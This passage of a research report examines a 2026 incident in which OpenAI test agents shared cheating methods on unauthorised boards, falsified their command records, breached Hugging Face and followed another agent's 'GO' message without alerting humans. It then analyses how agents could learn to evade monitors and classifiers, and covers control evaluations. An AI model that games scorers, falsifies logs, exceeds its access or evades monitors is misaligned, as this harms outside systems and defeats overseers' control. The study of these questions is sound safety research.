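| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which shuts them out on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
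| 19–21 July | After another alert, OpenAI stops the tests, connects its agents to the intrusion and discloses their role |

About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

The rebuilding of Artifactory accidentally tested whether the agents needed old messages to start cooperating. OpenAI had erased the earlier message board, but the agents built a new one within about a day of the tests resuming. Their readiness to do so must therefore have come from the models' training or from the situation itself. OpenAI found evidence that it came from training. The research model had been trained while the earlier board was in use, and serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply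 during one of its training runs. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems also rose sharply, and some of these attempts had earned rewards.

### Techniques

Within an hour of the first message on the main board, an agent suggested a way to work out the flag for any task without solving it. Another agent later confirmed that the method worked. Agents also posted credentials, code and reports of successful attacks, and other agents reused them.

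The spread of one technique, falsifying the recorded output of an agent's own commands, is especially well documented. At least three agents seem to have found ways to do this, but their methods did not spread. On 9 July, another agent posted ready-made code for it. By the end of that day, at least 30 agents had falsified part of their records, and Wijk and colleagues eventually found 96 transcripts with such changes. The changes they found were small tests. The timestamps are reconstructed, so the order of the earliest cases is uncertain, but the rapid increase after the code was posted is good evidence that agents learned the technique by reading.

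Techniques also passed between different models. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model found access keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator access. Similar dispositions could explain why the earlier and later agents tried the same kind of attack, but not how the later agents got the keys.

### A mistaken belief about the scorer

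Once agents could work out any flag, they could have passed by submitting it, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how they had obtained it. But their instructions said they would fail if they used anything other than the specified flaw. Some agents also read the benchmark's paper and public code, which described a check on how flags were obtained, and concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained without using the specified flaw.

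Agents on the board called themselves "poisoned" if they had already seen their flag by illegitimate means, and they warned newcomers not to look at theirs. They spent days trying to deceive a check that did not exist. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this did not improve their scores.

The board probably helped spread the mistake, but an agent could also have reached the same conclusion from the instructions and the public code. The mistake was hard to correct because a run ended when the agent submitted its answer, so no agent could return and report its score. Agents corrected one another when they could observe the result. For example, when their computing environments did not restart at a predicted time, they dropped the prediction.

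Some agents tried to get around the lack of feedback by leaving scripts that would send information to the board after the agents had submitted. One script revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found no report that a submission had passed, but could not determine how the last attempt ended.

In Vaid's experiments, agents could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. The agents on this board had no proof that anyone had fooled the scorer, yet they kept working on ways to do so. They did see others get past network restrictions and Hugging Face's security, which may have been enough to encourage them.

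### A shared goal

Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to label the motives that 100 agents expressed around the time they joined the attack. An agent could have several:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
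| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not check these labels in detail. Taken at face value, the labels suggest that most agents were still trying to get a passing score and that relatively few aimed to help the group. But the two goals could overlap, since information about the scorer would help every agent that had an impossible task.

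Some agents acted against their own interests. They ran experiments that could end their runs or ruin their chance of passing, so that others could learn from the results. One hesitated to give up its remaining budget, but appears to have agreed after another agent argued that it was already "poisoned" and that the information would help hundreds of others. Such a sacrifice seemed small to an agent that mistakenly expected to fail anyway.

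OpenAI provided the clearest sign that a message changed an agent's conduct. An agent planning to run code on Hugging Face's systems wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued, describing the message as authorisation. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool, and this training may have made them more willing to follow such messages.

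Messages could also restrain agents. One agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering. A few agents refused to take part in the attack, and one of them called it "clearly unethical."

Most agents that recognised the problem carried on anyway. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the task's scope, then wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In their searches, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did. When agents wrote about falsifying their records, they meant to fool the automated scorer and rarely mentioned deceiving people.

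### Who found the board

More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack. This is weaker evidence than it seems that misconduct spread through the messages, because these agents were far from a random sample. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and those that found the board had usually been searching Artifactory for a way to cheat.

It is unclear how strongly the messages spread rule-breaking, because the agents that read the board may already have been willing to break the rules. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) raises this problem. Suppose that 5% of agents would break the rules whatever they read, and that only those agents look where the board is. Reading the board would then predict rule-breaking almost perfectly, even if the messages made no agent more willing to break the rules. The messages may mainly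 have helped agents justify what they were already doing.

The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the board. Being stuck on a task and having more time to reason could have led agents both to cheat and to find the messages.

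The available transcripts cannot distinguish between these explanations. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for the board's location and the prefix agents used for messages, and the rest by searching for signs of the intrusion. The set therefore contains no comparison group of similar agents that never encountered the board.

On 11 July, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90% within hours of a report that part of it had worked. A general tendency to cheat cannot explain why hundreds of agents turned to the same target on the same day. The agents almost certainly got the target and the means from the messages, but the messages may not have made them any more willing to break rules.

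### Records that could separate the explanations

The most useful existing records would be transcripts of agents that ran on the same model, had the same tasks and reasoning budgets, and never found the board. If those agents attacked outside systems or tampered with their records nearly as often as the agents that read the board, reading it would explain little of the willingness to do so. Attempts would be a better measure than successes, because agents that never found the board lacked credentials and working code.

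Researchers could also compare each agent's behavior before and after its first visit to the board. They would need the same comparison group, because an agent that has spent longer on an impossible task may cheat more anyway. The tests had been running for most of a day before the first new board appeared on 8 July, so researchers could use the earliest transcripts to see how agents behaved without one.

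Researchers could get a clearer answer from an experiment that randomly assigned agents to a board that was empty or contained only harmless messages, only techniques, only the false claim about the scorer, or only appeals to help the group. Comparing agents given solvable tasks with agents given impossible ones would show how much the messages matter when honest success is possible. The experiment would have to run in an environment with no connection to real systems.

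OpenAI encrypted the research model and locked its own researchers out of it, which makes a direct rerun difficult. The investigators could not query it either. GPT-5.6 Sol is still available, but it accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped training and using the research model on 25 July. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It removed Artifactory from the affected research environment, tightened network restrictions and moved risky code into more isolated virtual machines.

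Under its new rules, OpenAI monitors the written reasoning in all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After the most serious alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The monitors may give less warning of other incidents, because OpenAI used what it learned from this one to make them better at recognising such behaviour.

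OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. Letting models stop looks promising, since GPT-5 cheated far less in Zhong and colleagues' tests when it could flag an impossible task. In a new ExploitGym evaluation, OpenAI found that its production software and standing instructions could reduce the rate of attempts to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. If the same is true of the research model, its behaviour depended heavily on its context, even though training had made such attempts more likely.

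### Disputes over the interpretation

OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as looking online for solutions to their tasks, whereas Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. The two accounts differ partly in emphasis. Most of the 100 agents expressed both motives, and records of earlier attempts could show both a solution and how the scorer had treated it.

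The July incident was unusual in scale, but the behaviour had appeared before. OpenAI's own timeline includes similar conduct during ordinary training, and its researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. This history makes it harder to accept OpenAI's description of the incident as the product of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events".

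One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued for retiring ExploitGym because its many impossible tasks push agents towards cheating, and another agreed. Impossible tasks explain why so many agents looked for another route, but not why those agents kept going after recognising that the route led into another company's systems.

Other commenters objected that OpenAI had set the investigation's dates and questions and could redact the results. Wijk and colleagues say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although it was one of the models under investigation. They found that it sometimes described misconduct too charitably. The agents' motives are much less certain than the scale of the messaging, which is fairly secure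 because Wijk and colleagues traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced each one.

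## From fooling graders to evading monitors and classifiers

Behavior aimed at a grader can be obvious to anyone watching the agent. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) once ran a cybersecurity test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and it set off a security alert when it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the test's infrastructure. The attempt might have helped the model pass, but it was also the kind of behavior monitors are meant to detect.

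The evidence about refusals and graders extends to monitors only if four conditions are true: the model can see which past actions the monitor caught, those examples share a usable pattern, the model is able to act on that pattern, and it is inclined to do so. Because all four must be true, the argument can be weak even when each condition looks likely. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be about 24%. Even if one of the conditions is false, a model could still get past a weak monitor using what it knows from training.

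### Whether the agent sees the verdict

A grader usually returns its verdict to the model it evaluates, but a monitor doesn't have to. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes how AI companies watch the agents they use for their own work. A separate model reads transcripts of the agents' past actions and flags suspicious ones, and people decide how to respond. The agent may have finished its session by then, in which case the verdict never enters its context.

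Other checks act immediately and have to give the agent some feedback. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier reviews each action before it happens. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the agent usually responds to a block by finding a safer way to proceed or asking the user. Cursor, another coding tool, has a similar classifier that, according to Cursor's *Auto review*, returns an explanation when it blocks an action. Agents need this information to do their job, but a dishonest agent could also use it to work out what triggers the classifier.

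These blocks are fairly infrequent, occurring in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of the companies using auto mode. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. An agent can therefore see at most twenty examples of blocked conduct in one session, compared with the hundreds of dialogues in a many-shot attack. Persistent memory could let these examples accumulate across sessions.

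An agent can also learn from the absence of a reaction. Suppose it does not know whether a monitor can recognise some kind of misconduct. If the monitor can, it catches 90% of attempts; if it cannot, it catches none. Let v be the share of catches that the agent hears about. Each attempt that brings no reaction then multiplies the odds that the monitor cannot recognise this misconduct by

1/(1 − 0.9v)

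If the agent hears about every catch, one attempt without a reaction multiplies the odds by 10, and three such attempts multiply them by 1,000. If it hears about half of the catches, three such attempts multiply the odds by only about 6. If it hears about none, the odds don't change, however often it tries.

Collecting these examples is also risky. A failed submission to a grader usually loses the agent only some time, but a failed attempt to evade a monitor may alert a person. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers of monitoring meant to let staff intervene before an incident escalates. If a monitor catches 90% of attempts, an agent has a 0.1% chance of making three undetected. If staff shut the agent down, it cannot use what it learned, though other agents might if it left notes in a shared record.

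### Whether the examples share a usable pattern

In most of the grader experiments, every problem had the same kind of flaw, so an exploit that worked on one was likely to work on the next. A monitor's verdicts may be less consistent. AISI revised one of its cheating monitors several times to reduce false alarms, and warns that it may still miss some cases. An agent that had learned from the early verdicts would have learned some of the monitor's mistakes along with its rules, and the revisions would have changed some of both.

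Tests of auto mode give a rough idea of how quickly such lessons go out of date. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions. Anthropic then improved auto mode's classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. When Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

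An agent with a list of attacks that used to work would thus have found about half of them useless after one update. The other half still worked, so a monitor's blind spots can last long enough for an agent to learn them. People designed these attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, and no agent had to discover them from its own experience.

The agent also sees how people or software respond, which may differ from what the monitor flagged. GovAI points out that later filters at Anthropic can discard transcripts the monitor flagged as suspicious. To the agent, a discarded transcript would look the same as one the monitor had missed. Such errors make a pattern slower to learn, but the agent can still learn it if enough verdicts are correct.

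### Persuading the model and persuading the classifier

Many-shot attacks and invented personas work by getting a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. A separate classifier has its own weights and its own input, so the examples do not have the same effect on it. The examples may even make the attack easier to detect, since a program that screens prompts can look for long runs of suspicious dialogue.

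A separate classifier is less protected when it is a language model that reads the same conversation, so its protection depends on its input as well as its weights. In the essay-editing experiment described earlier, the judge gave inflated scores only when it had seen the preceding conversation. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, most of the verifiers were swayed when told that a test had been passed.

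Backslash Security, a security company, reports that the auto mode classifier does not receive the agent's reasoning, so the agent cannot use that reasoning to get a dangerous action approved. The classifier still needs some of the conversation to identify what the user wanted, because the same command may be harmless if the user asked for it and harmful otherwise. Any text it reads for this purpose could also mislead it.

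### Whether the model can act on the pattern

A model may be able to describe a rule without being able to use it. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), a set of text games with hidden rules, measures these abilities separately. Researchers show a model some demonstrations and ask it to state the rule, and they also measure how efficiently it completes tasks that depend on the rule. An agent might understand what triggers a monitor but find no way to take a forbidden action without triggering it. Another agent might act on a pattern it could not put into words, so a monitor that reads its reasoning would find no plan to evade it.

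Evading a monitor is also harder than passing a faulty test, because all the agent's visible actions have to look innocent. Often the easiest way to avoid being blocked again is to stop misbehaving, in which case the agent learns from the feedback to comply rather than to evade the monitor.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) report in *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* that models trained for the purpose learned from a monitor's past verdicts how to evade it. Without that training, the fairly small, open models they tested showed a weak form of the ability but did not evade the monitor when prompted to. More capable models might do better, and ordinary training might strengthen the ability by accident, but the study establishes neither. It also provides little evidence about whether models are inclined to evade monitors, since the researchers set evasion as the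 goal.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, which would make it easier for an agent that found such a pattern to act on it.

### Whether the model is disposed to evade

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied how often models engage in "metagaming", their term for reasoning about scoring or oversight that is not part of the scenario the model has been given. They consider it a prerequisite for circumventing monitoring, though it does no harm in itself. Metagaming became more common in OpenAI's o3 during training meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training.

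Later training reduced metagaming much more in one test than in another. In a scenario that strongly pushed the model to pursue a goal and tempted it to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. On an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model in the log scenario had become better behaved for good reasons or had merely stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

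Metagaming seems to be much rarer in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal conversations with its programming agent, Codex. That figure includes only reasoning that the model wrote down, and it is a poor guide to unusual situations such as the July incident, in which reasoning about the scorer was common.

Thinking about oversight can also restrain a model. In one test, a model that had been told not to use code for its calculations reasoned that someone might see its tool calls, and decided to obey. A model that behaves well for this reason might behave worse after reading that a monitor had missed similar conduct, even if the example taught it no new method. Reading that such conduct was detected could improve its behavior, but probably only in part, since many of Vaid's agents still cheated after an audit or an AI reviewer had rejected the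 example.

The tendency to evade oversight therefore comes partly from the examples. An agent might start a session with no tendency to evade its monitor and pick one up from its notes or from another agent.

### Control evaluations

*AI Control*, an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes alignment from control. Alignment is meant to keep an agent from attempting harm, and control is meant to keep it from succeeding if it tries. In a control evaluation, a person or a model plays a hostile agent with a forbidden goal, and the evaluators measure how often the safeguards prevent harm.

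Redwood Research's *AI Control* describes this as measuring a model's capability to subvert safeguards instead of its propensity to do so. The evaluation assumes that the model is disposed to evade, which is useful because that disposition is hard to measure. The result still depends on how well the attacker performs. CSET notes that current control evaluations rely on attackers of roughly human skill, so it may be hard to tell when safeguards can no longer contain a more capable agent.

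Companies also test monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions a misaligned agent might take. As GovAI observes, the results are informative only if these transcripts resemble real attacks. The transcripts are also fixed, so these tests do not show whether an agent would adapt after being flagged.

### What a test with an empty context could miss

Tests often start every run with an empty context so that the runs are independent and easy to compare. This also erases anything the agent might have learned from earlier runs, so these tests only measure how often an agent gets past a monitor when it has no memory of earlier sessions. Suppose that rate is 1% and doubles with every ten sessions the agent remembers. After fifty sessions it would be 32%, but a thousand runs with an empty context would still give a figure of about 1%, and more runs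 would only make that estimate more precise.

Control researchers partly allow for this by assuming a very well-informed opponent. According to Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*, they often suppose that the AI knows exactly which safeguards are in use and can coordinate its strategy across all its instances. If safeguards withstand such an opponent, an agent may have little left to learn from experience. But an AI that knows which classifier is in use may still not know where that classifier makes mistakes, and a long series of verdicts could reveal them. A human attacker can learn them too, because the person remembers earlier attempts even if the evaluator clears the model's context. A model that plays the attacker in a test has no such memory if it starts afresh each time.

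Tests of a model's disposition have a similar gap. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that an AI with mostly benign motives could acquire dangerous ones during use and pass them on through shared context. It calls this the most plausible route to consistently hostile AI in the near future, though quite unlikely with current models. *Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* proposes starting tests partway through a session in which an agent has already misbehaved. Preliminary results suggest that leading models sometimes continue the misconduct, but companies rarely report such tests.

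*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, says that persistence creates problems that "episodic evaluation is not built to see". *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested for such problems by giving agents with and without memory the same emails in the same order. The agents with memory committed more safety violations. But the emails changed over time, so this comparison could not show whether longer experience made the agents less safe. To test this, the researchers saved each agent's memory at several points and ran the same test cases with each saved version.

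Evaluators could test monitors in the same way. They could save an agent's memory after 0, 10 and 50 monitored sessions, give the agent the same forbidden goal with each saved memory, and compare how often the monitor catches it. A parallel set of memories without the monitor's verdicts would show whether any drop in detection came from learning about the monitor or just from a longer memory. The evaluators would have to restore the saved memory before every run, or the agent could learn from the test itself.
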